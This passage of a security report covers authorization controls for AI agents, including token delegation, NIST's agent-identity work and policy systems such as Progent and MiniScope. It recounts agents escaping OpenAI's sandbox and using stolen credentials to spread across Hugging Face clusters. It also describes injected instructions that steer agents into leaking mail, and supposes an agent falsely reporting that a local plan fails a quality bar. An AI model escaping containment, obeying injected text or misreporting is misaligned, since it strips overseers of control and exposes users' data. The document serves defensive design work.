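The agents needed unknown flaws to cross the boundaries around OpenAI's sandbox and Hugging Face's production systems. Once inside Hugging Face, they mostly used valid credentials and overly broad permissions to spread from one worker to several clusters. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code, and trackr.live interprets the timeline the same way. Both worked from published accounts, so their agreement does not independently confirm those accounts. OpenAI puts more weight on the unknown flaws, the unexpected coordination between agents and the indirect network paths.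 The two views are compatible, because the flaws and the permissions mattered at different stages of the intrusion.

Narrower permissions would probably not have kept the agents out of the first worker, because any user may publish a dataset and the flaw was in how Hugging Face's software opened it. Encrypting the stored secrets would not have helped much either, as trackr.live points out, since the agents used accounts that were allowed to read them.

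The signing key would have remained a problem even with better storage. A company can keep such a key in a service that signs tokens without releasing the key, but an intruder who takes over a program allowed to request signatures can still have the service sign forged tokens. trackr.live therefore recommends also checking each token's contents before the service signs it.

Permissions inside the cluster also offer limited protection once an agent controls a whole machine, because it can read the secrets of every program running there. Limiting that damage means keeping sensitive programs off machines that open strangers' files.

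With those exceptions, narrower permissions would have helped a great deal. If the storage driver had been unable to start programs, the worker's account unable to read the connector's secret, and the connector limited to one cluster, the agents would have needed another flaw or credential at each point. They might have found one, since there were so many agents and they found a new way out of OpenAI's sandbox within two days of the repair. But finding and exploiting a flaw takes time and produces failed attempts that a defender can notice, while the connector's credential worked immediately on two clusters.

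## Giving an agent its own identity and a delegation that can only shrink

The Hugging Face tokens on the agents' message board did not show which agent was using them, and nothing limited them to one task. A company can avoid both problems by giving each agent its own identity and issuing it a separate credential for each task. Most of the standards this requires already exist, but none is sufficient on its own.

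### What each credential should record

Suppose that at 14:00 the finance manager asks the assistant to read twelve approved records, draft her report, get comments on the draft from the reviewing agent and send the result to one recipient. Each credential used should record who is acting, for whom, which operation they may perform, on which resource and until when.

| Handover | Who acts | For whom | Operations | Resources | Until |
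|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to assistant | Report assistant | Finance manager | Read records, edit and comment on the draft, send the report | Twelve records, one draft, one recipient | 17:00 |
| Assistant to document store | Report assistant | Finance manager | Read | Twelve records | 14:10 |
| Assistant to reviewer | Reviewing agent, brought in by the assistant | Finance manager | Read and comment | The draft | 14:30 |

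The second and third credentials allow nothing that the first does not. If P₀ is the set of operations that the manager delegated and Pₙ is the set that remains after n handovers, attenuation requires that

Pₙ ⊆ Pₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ P₀

and that no credential expires later than the one it came from. The reviewer could pass part of its job to a third agent, and that agent could not send e-mail on the manager's behalf, because the reviewer has no such permission to give.

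The rule limits the permissions passed along the delegation chain, but an agent may have access from other sources. If the reviewer's machine also holds an old payroll key, the reviewer can still use it.

### Establishing which program is calling

The report assistant first has to prove its identity to the authorization server. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* (27 August 2026) argues that every agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the person or system that operates it. An agent that borrows its user's credentials has no identifier, credentials or permissions of its own.

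The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a standard for naming workloads, which are running programs. An administrator registers a description of the assistant, such as the container image it runs from and the service account it runs under. When the assistant starts, it requests its identity from a helper program on the same machine. The helper uses information from the operating system or cluster to identify which program sent the request, then compares that program with the registered description. If they match, the assistant receives a short-lived signed document, which the helper replaces before it expires. The assistant needs no stored password to get started, so nobody has to put one in a settings file.

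A SPIFFE identity doesn't show what the program is doing or for whom. An assistant that follows an injected instruction still matches its description and gets the same document, and a single copy of the program that serves fifty managers uses the same workload identity for all of them. SPIFFE also depends on the security of the machine running the program. An intruder who takes over a machine, as the agents did at Hugging Face, can usually obtain the identity of every program registered there.

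Companies also have to choose how long an agent's identity should last. Booth and colleagues ask whether it should be fixed or exist for only one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. A fixed identity lets an administrator link faults that occur weeks apart, but a thief can't reuse a single-task identity after the task ends. The report assistant could have a fixed name, with a new task number in each token.

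Agents on employees' own computers are harder to identify. NIST notes that they often run under the employee's local account, which makes it difficult to keep a central register of agents.

### Recording who acts for whom

The workload identity doesn't mention the finance manager. OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020 also known as RFC 8693, can combine the two identities in one token:

1. The manager logs in, and the company's authorization server issues a token in her name.
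2. The assistant sends this token back to the server as the "subject token", along with its own identity document as the "actor token". It also specifies the service it wants to call and the permissions it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for this manager.
4. The server issues a new token with the manager as its subject and the assistant in a field called "act", for actor.

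The reviewing agent repeats the exchange when its turn comes, using the token it received from the assistant and its own identity document. In simplified form, its new token contains:

```
subject:    finance manager
actor:      reviewing agent
              earlier actor: report assistant
for use at: document store
operations: read, comment
resource:   draft report
expires:    14:30
```

This keeps the document store from recording every request as the manager's, as it would if agents simply passed her token along. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token makes the agent indistinguishable from the user, so a company has to configure its server to record the actor.

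Token exchange does not guarantee attenuation, because the server's own rules determine what goes into the new token. A carelessly configured server could issue one with more permissions than the token it received. Under the standard, a service should also base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and treat the record of earlier actors as information. The document store's log would therefore show that an untrusted agent had taken part earlier, but the store should not refuse the request because of it.

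### Specifying the exact records

An ordinary OAuth scope such as "records.read" covers every record in the store. NIST explains that concern over such coarse, static scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests. This OAuth extension lets a program describe the access it wants in a structured form. The assistant's request could list the resource type "document", the action "read" and the identifiers of the twelve records. The authorization server can put the same details into the token for the document store to check.

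With such a token, the assistant would no longer need access to the whole finance folder just because "records.read" was the narrowest scope available. But the extension works only if the document store can tell individual records apart when it checks a request. It would not have helped PocketOS, for example, unless Railway had also built tokens that allowed domain changes but not volume deletion. Someone also has to work out which twelve records the manager meant, since no token format can do that.

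### Tying a token to its holder

Even a narrow bearer token works for anyone who steals it until it expires. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension from 2023, prevents this with a pair of cryptographic keys. The assistant keeps the private key and sends the public one to the authorization server, which puts a fingerprint of it in the token. With every request, the assistant signs a short statement containing the type of request, the address called, the time and a unique number. The document store checks the signature against the fingerprint. Someone who copies the token out of a log can't produce the signature, so the store refuses their request.

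Mutual TLS has the same effect through the encrypted connection. The assistant presents a certificate when it connects, and the token works only with that certificate. A SPIFFE document can serve as the certificate, which saves managing a second set of keys. But many companies route traffic through a proxy that ends the encrypted connection, and the proxy then has to pass on the certificate's details reliably.

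Binding the Drift tokens to private keys would have made the stolen tokens useless to the intruder, but only if the keys had been stored somewhere the intruder could not read, rather than beside the tokens.

A bound token also shows only that the right program sent a request. If the assistant follows an instruction in a supplier's invoice, it still signs the resulting request with the correct key. DPoP's statement doesn't cover the contents of the request, so the signature can't later show what the assistant asked the service to do.

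### Tokens that their holders can narrow

With token exchange, an agent has to contact the authorization server at every handover. Macaroons, a type of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token by itself. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats and a code that protects them. The issuer has a secret key K and computes the code in steps:

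s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, first caveat)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, second caveat)

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the code. Each step uses the previous code as its key, and the holder receives only the latest code.

Suppose the assistant has a macaroon whose one caveat is "draft report only", so it holds s₁. It adds the caveat "expires at 14:30", computes s₂ and sends the longer macaroon to the reviewer. The reviewer can add more caveats in the same way, but it can't remove the time limit, because that would require s₁, which it doesn't have and can't derive from s₂. The document store has K, so it can repeat the calculation, compare the result with the code it received and check that every caveat holds.

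One weakness is that the store needs K to check a macaroon, and anyone with K can also create one without caveats. Biscuit, a newer design, uses public-key signatures instead, so the store can check tokens with the issuer's public key, which does not let it forge them.

Both designs prevent a holder from widening a token, but neither requires the holder to narrow it before passing it on. A careless or manipulated assistant could send the reviewer its own macaroon unchanged. This would satisfy the attenuation rule, since the reviewer would have no more permission than the assistant, but it would give the reviewer more than its job requires. An authorization server can require a narrower token at each exchange, which may justify the extra traffic when the agents are the main worry.

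### Keeping secrets out of the agent's hands

Many services, including the assistant's chart service, still accept only an ordinary API key. A company can give the key to a custodian, a component that uses it on the agent's behalf. The assistant sends its chart request to the custodian under its own identity. If the assistant may use the service, the custodian adds the key and forwards the request. Berzinski (2026) states the principle in the title of an opinion piece, *Artificial intelligence agents need access, not secrets*. Anthropic's new rules for outside evaluators also apply it by keeping API keys outside the sandbox where the model runs.

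A custodian prevents the most common leak Chen and colleagues found in agent skills, where debugging output exposed a token to the model. The model can't repeat a key it has never seen. But it can still get the custodian to use the key for a harmful request, so the custodian needs rules about individual operations as well as which agent may use which key.

A custodian also gathers many secrets in one place, as OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials did. Such storage releases secrets to any program with permission to read them. A custodian that uses keys without releasing them is safer, but an intruder who takes over the custodian can use everything it holds.

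### An experiment with a combined broker

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that combines several of these mechanisms. It issues a new token at every handover and checks every tool call. They designed it to meet eight requirements:

1. Every agent's authority can be traced cryptographically to a person's grant.
2. Each delegation can only narrow permissions.
3. A stolen token does not work for any other program.
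4. Tokens expire quickly.
5. Keys and secrets rotate automatically.
6. A revocation reaches the enforcement points promptly.
7. A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to its delegation chain.
8. Components outside the model make the authorization decisions.

They compared nine standards and token designs with this list, and none met all eight requirements. For example, token exchange and the attenuating tokens cover the first two, while DPoP covers only the third. They also found no standard way to combine these standards and designs so that each handover produces a token that is narrower, bound to its new holder, short-lived and enforced outside the model.

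They also rated four widely used frameworks against the list. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements by default, and MCP met some, but most of those only partly. The LangGraph result is the firmest. It comes from running the software rather than reading code or a specification, and a separate audit they cite, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. The MCP ratings are less certain because Dantuluri and Sundi's two tables are inconsistent about whether MCP partly covers rotation, revocation and audit. Dantuluri and Sundi also invite readers to check their assessments of the standards.

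The broker is about 160 lines of Python. It blocked four kinds of attack that all succeeded against a comparison system, in which agents shared one broad token and the model decided what to allow. The comparison system had none of the eight protections, so it was almost certain to fail. The attacks on the broker itself are better evidence. The broker resisted all 11 attempts to defeat its design, such as removing a condition or using a token derived from a revoked one, and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens.

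This broker also produced the drop in a compromised sub-agent's reach from 8,100 actions to 1.5 on average.

A check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and an exchange took about 5.4. These times are too short to include a trip across a network, so a broker on a separate machine would be slower. Even a few milliseconds would add little to the wait for a model that takes a second to respond. By comparison, VotalAI's commercial product takes around 190 milliseconds to check a request with a content-safety model.

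All these results assume that the enforcement points are trustworthy and that workload identities are sound. Dantuluri and Sundi tested the second assumption by letting an attacker present the victim's identity document, and the stolen token then worked. They did not connect the broker to any of the four frameworks or test it with a live model. They also have not released the code, which makes the tests hard to repeat. Independent repetition would be especially useful because they work at VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

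The broker stops a confused deputy from acting outside the delegated task, but, like capabilities, it can't prevent misuse of the permissions the task requires.

### What MCP's authorization covers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies some of these methods to the connection between an agent and its tools. Under its 28 July specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a protected server accepts OAuth access tokens, and the application connecting to it acts as an OAuth client. Each token is valid at only one MCP server.

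The July revision also covers applications that use several authorization servers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, an application must now check which server issued an authorization response whenever the response identifies the issuer. The application must also store its client credentials separately for each issuer and must not present one issuer's credentials to another (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If an MCP server switches to a new authorization server, the application must register again. These rules make it harder for a hostile authorization server to obtain credentials or responses meant for an honest one.

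The protocol is less strict about how much access an application requests. The Model Context Protocol project recommends requesting only the scopes an operation needs, starting with those the server specifies when it refuses the first request. If the server specifies none, the application should request every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum for basic use, with further scopes added on request. If an operator lists every scope, applications that use this fallback will request them all.

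The MCP specification doesn't cover how the authorization server works, including how it decides what to grant. By Dantuluri and Sundi's reading, it also has no rule that narrows permissions from one agent to the next and no record of a delegation that passes through several agents. When the report assistant brings in the reviewer, MCP can protect each agent's connection to the document store, but it has no way to inform the store that the reviewer is working for the assistant.

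The previous revision, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), made authorization optional and did not apply its rules to servers that run on the user's machine and exchange text directly with the application. Such servers typically take credentials from the machine's settings, which brings back the stored keys that OAuth was supposed to replace.

For now, weak deployment is probably a bigger problem than gaps in the specification. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, examined 7,973 live servers and found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. It tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. The study predates the July revision, which can't help until operators adopt it.

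### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST is trying to show companies how to apply the existing standards. It published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper focuses on agents inside an organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

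The August blog post drew on those responses. It criticises shared credentials, long-lived keys, overly broad access, agents that run under local user accounts, and heavy reliance on human approval. It describes most of these as old identity problems that agents make worse, and recommends starting with standards companies already have.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. FedScoop reports that the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that runs the agent project, also outlined an effort that month to demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents in a DevSecOps environment, where security checks are part of software development. Michael Ogata, a NIST computer scientist, discussed this work in GovCIO Media's *NIST Explores AI’s Role in DevSecOps*. One aim of the work is to keep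 agents' actions traceable to accountable people.

The agency followed this with ten principles on 27 October. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) sets them out, and Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. Unlike the concept paper, the principles also cover consumer agents.

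NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and eventually a practice guide with worked examples, and it accepts comments on a rolling basis through the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) Companies therefore have official advice on what to aim for, but not yet a design that NIST has built and tested.

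### New standards or stricter use of existing ones

Some identity specialists support NIST's preference for existing standards. The Better Identity Coalition, in comments summarised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, stresses that any discussion of agent security should start with identity. An OpenID Foundation (2026) group, responding to a separate NIST request, describes a mismatch between the fine-grained control that users and agents expect and what organisations have put in place. It calls the identity layer "still maturing in its use and deployment". On this view, companies should finish deploying what they have before looking for something new.

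Aegis Labs (2026), in its response to the concept paper, argues that systems designed for people and service accounts do not extend cleanly to agents. It wants to treat agents as a third class of actor with a separate authorization model. Hushmesh, in a comment under NIST's August article, argues that when one company's agent calls another company's service, the second company has to rely on the first's infrastructure, staff and key management, none of which it can inspect. Each further company in the chain adds more to take on trust. Hushmesh wants cryptographic links that would make these dependencies verifiable. Both organisations are developing the kind of system they recommend.

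Other respondents want additions to the current systems. SpruceID, which builds identity software, proposes replacing permissions scattered across individual resources with signed authorization policies that any system can check. *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026), which sets out the position of the password company 1Password, treats agent identity as separate problems, including enrolment and authentication. A single new standard would be unlikely to solve them all.

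The incidents so far mostly support stricter use of existing standards. The PocketOS agent found a token with account-wide permissions, the Drift thief used stolen refresh tokens, and the connector at Hugging Face had one credential for several clusters. Existing standards already supported narrow, short-lived and bound credentials, which would have prevented or reduced much of the damage.

The case for something new is stronger when one agent hands work to another. NIST itself points to unfinished specifications such as Transaction Tokens, which would carry the original authorization through a series of calls and help narrow it along the way. Dantuluri and Sundi's experiment with a broker suggests that an agreed combination of existing methods could be enough inside one company, where every agent can rely on the same broker. Two companies that do business through agents may not trust a common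 broker. The experiment did not cover that case, which is where Hushmesh's objection is hardest to answer.

Better identity standards of either kind would not stop an agent from doing harm with access it was properly given. Another commenter under NIST's article wrote that "permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". The reviewer might have a valid credential for commenting on the draft and use it to insert a false figure.

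### The privacy cost of traceable agents

A record that connects every action an agent takes to a person also shows what that person has been doing. Booth and colleagues propose linking agents to specific users and tracking where prompts and other data came from. For a payment, this may be no more intrusive than an ordinary bank record. But employees also ask assistants how to word a complaint about their manager or which clinics their insurance covers. If the log keeps prompts with the employee's name, anyone who can read it sees these questions as well as which files the assistant opened.

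A log that nobody can alter is good evidence after an incident, but it makes it hard to erase personal data when someone has a legal right to have it erased. A company can avoid some of this conflict by putting only the operation, the resource and a task number in the permanent log, and keeping the prompts elsewhere with tighter access and a deletion date.

Delegation tokens can also disclose personal details outside the company. If the assistant's token for the chart service names the finance manager and every agent involved, the service learns who ordered the report and something about how the company organises its work. The token exchange standard recommends including only the data needed, and allows a token to represent the user by a pseudonym. The authorization server could give the chart service a random number instead of the manager's name, and keep a record of whom the number refers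 to. Using a different number for each service would also prevent two services from combining what they know about her.

The drawback is that the chart service would depend on the company to investigate misuse. The service could report the number and block the assistant, but it couldn't tell whether the same manager was responsible for a problem at another service. If the service and the company have a business relationship, a contract can require the company to help.

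Consumer agents have no employer to keep such a record. NIST notes that a business may struggle to tell a customer's agent from the customer, especially when the two share a login. It also notes that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, is in the early stages of developing credentials that bind an agent to its user. These credentials would help a bank that has to know whose instructions it is following. If ordinary websites also required them, people who use agents to look things up would lose much of the anonymity they have when they browse for themselves.

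## Writing down what an agent may do, and who approves exceptions

A token can list the twelve records that the finance manager approved, but somebody first has to turn her request into rules that a program can check. Shajari (2026) points out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that employees sometimes choose not to do something they have permission to do, because it would be inappropriate or someone else ought to decide. A company can't count on an agent to show the same restraint, so its written policy has to include limits that nobody would bother to spell out for a person.

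### A policy for the report assistant

In the following policy, D1 is the draft report, and Alice is the one person outside the company who should receive it. "Ask" means the manager must confirm the action first.

```
refuse everything except:

allow  read    if record is one of R1 to R12           until 17:00
allow  edit    if document is D1                       until 17:00
allow  share   if document is D1
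               and recipient is the reviewing agent    until 14:30
ask    send    if document is D1
               and recipient is Alice                  until 17:00
```

A program can apply these rules because an agent acts through tool calls, which have a fixed form. Each call contains the tool's name and its arguments, such as a document and a recipient. If the assistant tries to send D1 to a supplier, the operation and the document match the last rule but the recipient doesn't, so the program refuses. It also refuses a request for a thirteenth record, even if that record would improve the report.

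*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which a company has to define least privilege: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the call can contain, how much data goes back to the model, and what permissions any sub-agent has. The policy above covers arguments and the handover to the reviewer, but it gives the model the full text of every record. If the records include staff bank details that the report doesn't need, another rule could remove them before the text reaches the model.

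### Rules that people write

The most direct way to get a policy is to have someone who knows the risks write it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for this. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response if the condition holds. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, require the user's confirmation. Other rules stop the agent, run a prepared action or make the model reconsider. Checking a condition takes a few milliseconds.

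AgentSpec lets an action go ahead unless a rule catches it, so whoever writes the rules has to foresee what could go wrong. A particular rule can be stricter and allow only what it lists. For example, one rule lets a household robot pour liquid only onto listed objects, such as houseplants.

Wang and colleagues first tested the rules on an agent that writes and runs code. They gave it 30 examples each of 25 kinds of risky instruction, and wrote one rule for each kind. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts (79%), according to the paper's table. The paper's headline figure of over 90% holds if we leave out two kinds of instruction for which the agent's code did not contain the requested defect. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. They had based the rules on descriptions of the same risks, so the test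 is weak evidence of how well the rules would catch risks that nobody has listed.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, using a tenth of the dangerous cases as examples. On the remaining cases, its rules caught 87% of the risky code. For the household robot, they report a recall of 71%, so the rules missed 29% of the dangerous cases. (They also describe 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which doesn't fit that recall. Elsewhere they give it as the precision, the share of blocked cases that were dangerous.) One of the model's rules prevented spills by banning pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Newer models would probably write better rules, but a vague requirement like "prevent unsafe results" doesn't specify which actions to block, whichever model writes the rules. Wang and colleagues recommend stating requirements more precisely, which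 gives part of the work back to people.

### Rules that a model derives for each task

An assistant that handles many kinds of task needs different rules for each. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system in which a model writes a policy for each task in a form that a person can verify. Because an outsider who could influence this model could obtain permissions through it, Conseca isolates the model and gives it only trusted context, such as data the user provided. The model would receive the finance manager's request but not the text of the records, where somebody might have hidden a line asking for a second recipient.

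This protection makes the policy somewhat less accurate, because a model with the full context could best judge which actions are appropriate. If the manager's request were "do what Alice asks for in her e-mail", a policy model that can't read the e-mail would have to guess what to allow.

Even trusted information should not always change a permission. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between settling a choice within a grant and expanding the grant. An agent can use the company directory to determine which address belongs to Alice, because she is already a permitted recipient. If a document includes a suggestion to copy in Bob, following it would be a new disclosure, so somebody with the authority to add recipients has to approve it.

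Google Cloud now uses Conseca's design in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to the UMass Amherst notice *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Before a tool call runs, the platform checks it against the user's intent and rules written in plain language. Google's adoption suggests that the design is practical, but it isn't evidence of how many attacks the design stops.

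Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, object that Conseca relies on a model to write the policy, with no deterministic check on the result. Their own system also has a model write the policy, and even lets it read untrusted text, but controls which of its changes take effect. They give this example:

1. A user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an e-mail from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that e-mail.
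2. The e-mail asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the chat service Slack. The model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. These add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model restricts posting to that name, and this change takes effect at once because it only removes permissions.
4. One of the recent e-mails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing a rule that allows it, the proposal again needs approval.

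Progent sorts the proposals with a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic. If C(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect without approval only when

C(P′) ⊆ C(P)

The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. It can do this because Progent's rules are conditions on tool names and arguments, such as "the recipient equals Alice" or "the amount is below 100". If it finds such a call, the change is an expansion. A model's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, whatever the model reads. The check doesn't guarantee that the first policy was right or that the approver will refuse a bad change.

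The table gives results for AgentSpec's hand-written robot rules and for Progent. AgentDojo and ASB are collections of test tasks in which attackers hide instructions in what an agent's tools return. Progent's figures come from the paper's 2026 revision, with GPT-4o as the model.

| Test | Harmful actions that succeeded without the system | With the system | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
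| AgentSpec, dangerous instructions to a robot | 0% to 79%, depending on the hazard | 0% | Fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Roughly unchanged |

These results don't show which system is better, because AgentSpec's robot received its dangerous instructions from the user, while Progent assumes that the user is honest and that outside material may be malicious. The table does show that with AgentSpec, the robot lost about one in thirteen of the legitimate tasks it would otherwise have completed.

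In the Progent tests, the approver accepted every expansion automatically, so careful review did not contribute to these figures. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which by itself reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, but that person was checking rules for an experiment and may have been more attentive than an employee with a deadline. Better models also reduce successful attacks but don't eliminate them. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

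Like Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, Progent can't stop an agent from misusing the permissions its task needs, so a seller could still manipulate a shopping agent into choosing one permitted product over another.

According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the field has no agreed criteria for judging authorization mechanisms. The paper recommends measuring how many attacks a mechanism prevents, how often it wrongly refuses an action, how much effort it requires from users and how much delay it adds. It also recommends that developers check whether the mechanism works with existing identity systems and preserves the records that auditors need.

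### Permissions computed for a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid writing new rules by using the OAuth scopes that services already offer. The agent submits a plan that lists its intended tool calls. MiniScope finds the scopes that allow each call, then computes the least sensitive set of scopes that covers the whole plan. In its simplest form, a calculation of this kind is:

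minimise Σ cₛxₛ

subject to Σ xₛ ≥ 1 for each call in the plan, summing over the scopes that allow that call

Here xₛ is 1 if MiniScope grants scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and cₛ is a weight that is larger for more sensitive scopes. MiniScope treats a scope that allows more tools as more sensitive. If a plan only needs to find and read e-mails, a read-only scope and a full-access scope would both cover it, and MiniScope would pick the read-only one.

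MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any scope not yet granted, as a phone does before an app uses the camera. It keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and blocks calls outside the approved scopes.

Zhu and colleagues used a language model to generate requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They compared the calculation with asking a model for the smallest set of permissions. Proprietary models found the best set for 70% to 83% of requests, and open-source models for 20% to 34%. The method added at most 7% to running time, and it revealed six real connectors with more permissions than they needed. These figures come from the December 2025 version of the paper, which was revised in 2026. The December version evaluated the size of the permission sets, the delay the system added and how often it interrupted users, so it is not direct evidence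 of how many attacks the system blocks or how many fewer tasks are completed because of it.

MiniScope can't restrict an agent more finely than the scopes allow. If a plan needs a scope for sending mail, a manipulated agent can use it to write to anyone. Xu also notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is always a single best set of scopes. When one possible grant risks more damage and another risks more disclosure, the weights in the calculation can determine which one is chosen without the user knowing there was a choice.

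### Choosing the plan first

MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for a plan the agent has already made, but the task may not need all of them. Suppose the report assistant plans to retrieve a large part of the company's finance data and send it to an outside analysis service. The permissions for this plan would be far more intrusive than those needed to read the twelve approved records and process them locally. If both plans would produce a satisfactory report, the task doesn't need the extra permissions.

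Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan as well as to its permissions. For a goal g, let Π_q(g) be the plans that would meet a required quality q. Let A(π) be the permissions that a plan π requires, and G the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

In the example, G allows the assistant to read twelve records, so only the local plan satisfies the condition. If several plans satisfy it, the agent should weigh how much each one accesses and discloses against its cost and the effort it requires from the user. If none does, the agent can propose a specific addition to the grant, offer a more limited report or ask what the manager wants.

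Some plans can't be clearly ranked against each other. For example, one may need sensitive files on the user's computer, while another may disclose less sensitive data to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such plans as alternatives with their trade-offs. Tests of agents can easily miss these cases. ToolPrivBench, an example Xu gives, scores whether agents use a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, but its developers discard scenarios during human review if it isn't clear which tool is more powerful.

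An agent biased toward the outside service could also get around the condition by reporting that local processing doesn't meet the quality threshold, and the manager might have no easy way to check. It would be safer for her to set the standard before she sees the plans, perhaps by specifying which figures and comparisons the report must contain.

An agent may also need to explore before it can tell which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing this exploration separately, with less access than the task will need. The report assistant could first get permission to see the records' titles, then ask to read their contents once it has a plan.

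### How a restriction gets lost

A system can carry out the right policy wrongly if it drops some of the policy's limits along the way. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send a particular summary, S, to Alice.

| Stage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The user's approval | Sending S to Alice |
| The written policy | Operation: send. Content: S. Recipient: Alice |
| The agent's credential | Sending mail |
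| The mail service's check | Any message to anyone, if the credential is valid |

The system drops the policy's limits on content and recipient when it turns the policy into a general permission to send mail. An injected instruction could then lead the agent to send S to Bob or a salary list to a supplier. The written policy is correct, and the mail service works as intended when it accepts the credential.

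Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives all the effects those controls allow in practice, and α translates these effects into the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The controls must allow only effects that, once translated, are in ⟦P⟧.

In the example, the policy permits only sending S to Alice. The credential also permits sending S to Bob, so the condition fails even if the agent never does so. A company therefore can't establish that the condition holds by watching an agent follow the policy for a month.

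Ordinary OAuth scopes, such as "records.read", make this kind of loss likely because they don't name particular items or recipients. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, a system that derives permission for specific operations from the user's instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies two difficulties with this approach: instructions can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended.

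If a mail service has no recipient limits, a company can put a component in front of it that checks each message before passing it on. The component has to determine what each request will do. If "Alice" is a mailing list with forty members, a check of the name alone will let the summary go to all of them.

A tool's behaviour can change while its name and arguments stay the same. For example, a tool that summarises documents may start sending them to an outside service after an update. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with an "effect contract", which describes what the tool may read and change, what data it may send, and to whom. A check that relies on the contract may miss a violation if the contract omits a possible effect, or block permitted work if it includes effects that the tool can't produce.

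A program can verify the condition automatically only when the policy and the descriptions of effects use a simple enough logic, the translation never understates what a call affects, and the agent has no way around the checks. The condition also covers only one kind of error, so a system that refused every message would satisfy it even though Alice would never get her summary.

### What the approver sees

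A policy that denies access by default will also block some reasonable requests. If record R4 refers to an appendix in another folder, the report assistant has to ask for access, and the policy should specify who can grant it. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". This restriction prevents the source from inserting other instructions, but doesn't give it the authority to approve the release.

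They recommend that an approval request explain what additional access it would permit and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. For the appendix, the manager might see:

> The report assistant has requested read access to Appendix B in the audit folder until 17:00. Record R4 refers to it. This would add one document to the twelve you approved. Without it, the report will leave out the breakdown of costs.

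"Allow access to the audit folder?" would be quicker to read, but she would be agreeing to much more. Naming the source of the request also helps, because she might react differently if it came from a supplier's invoice. The system should fill in the operation, resource and recipient from the actual tool call. If the agent wrote the whole approval request, a hidden instruction could influence the description as well as the action. In the bug-fixing assistant that IBM researchers tested, project owners could approve text that they couldn't see on the page.

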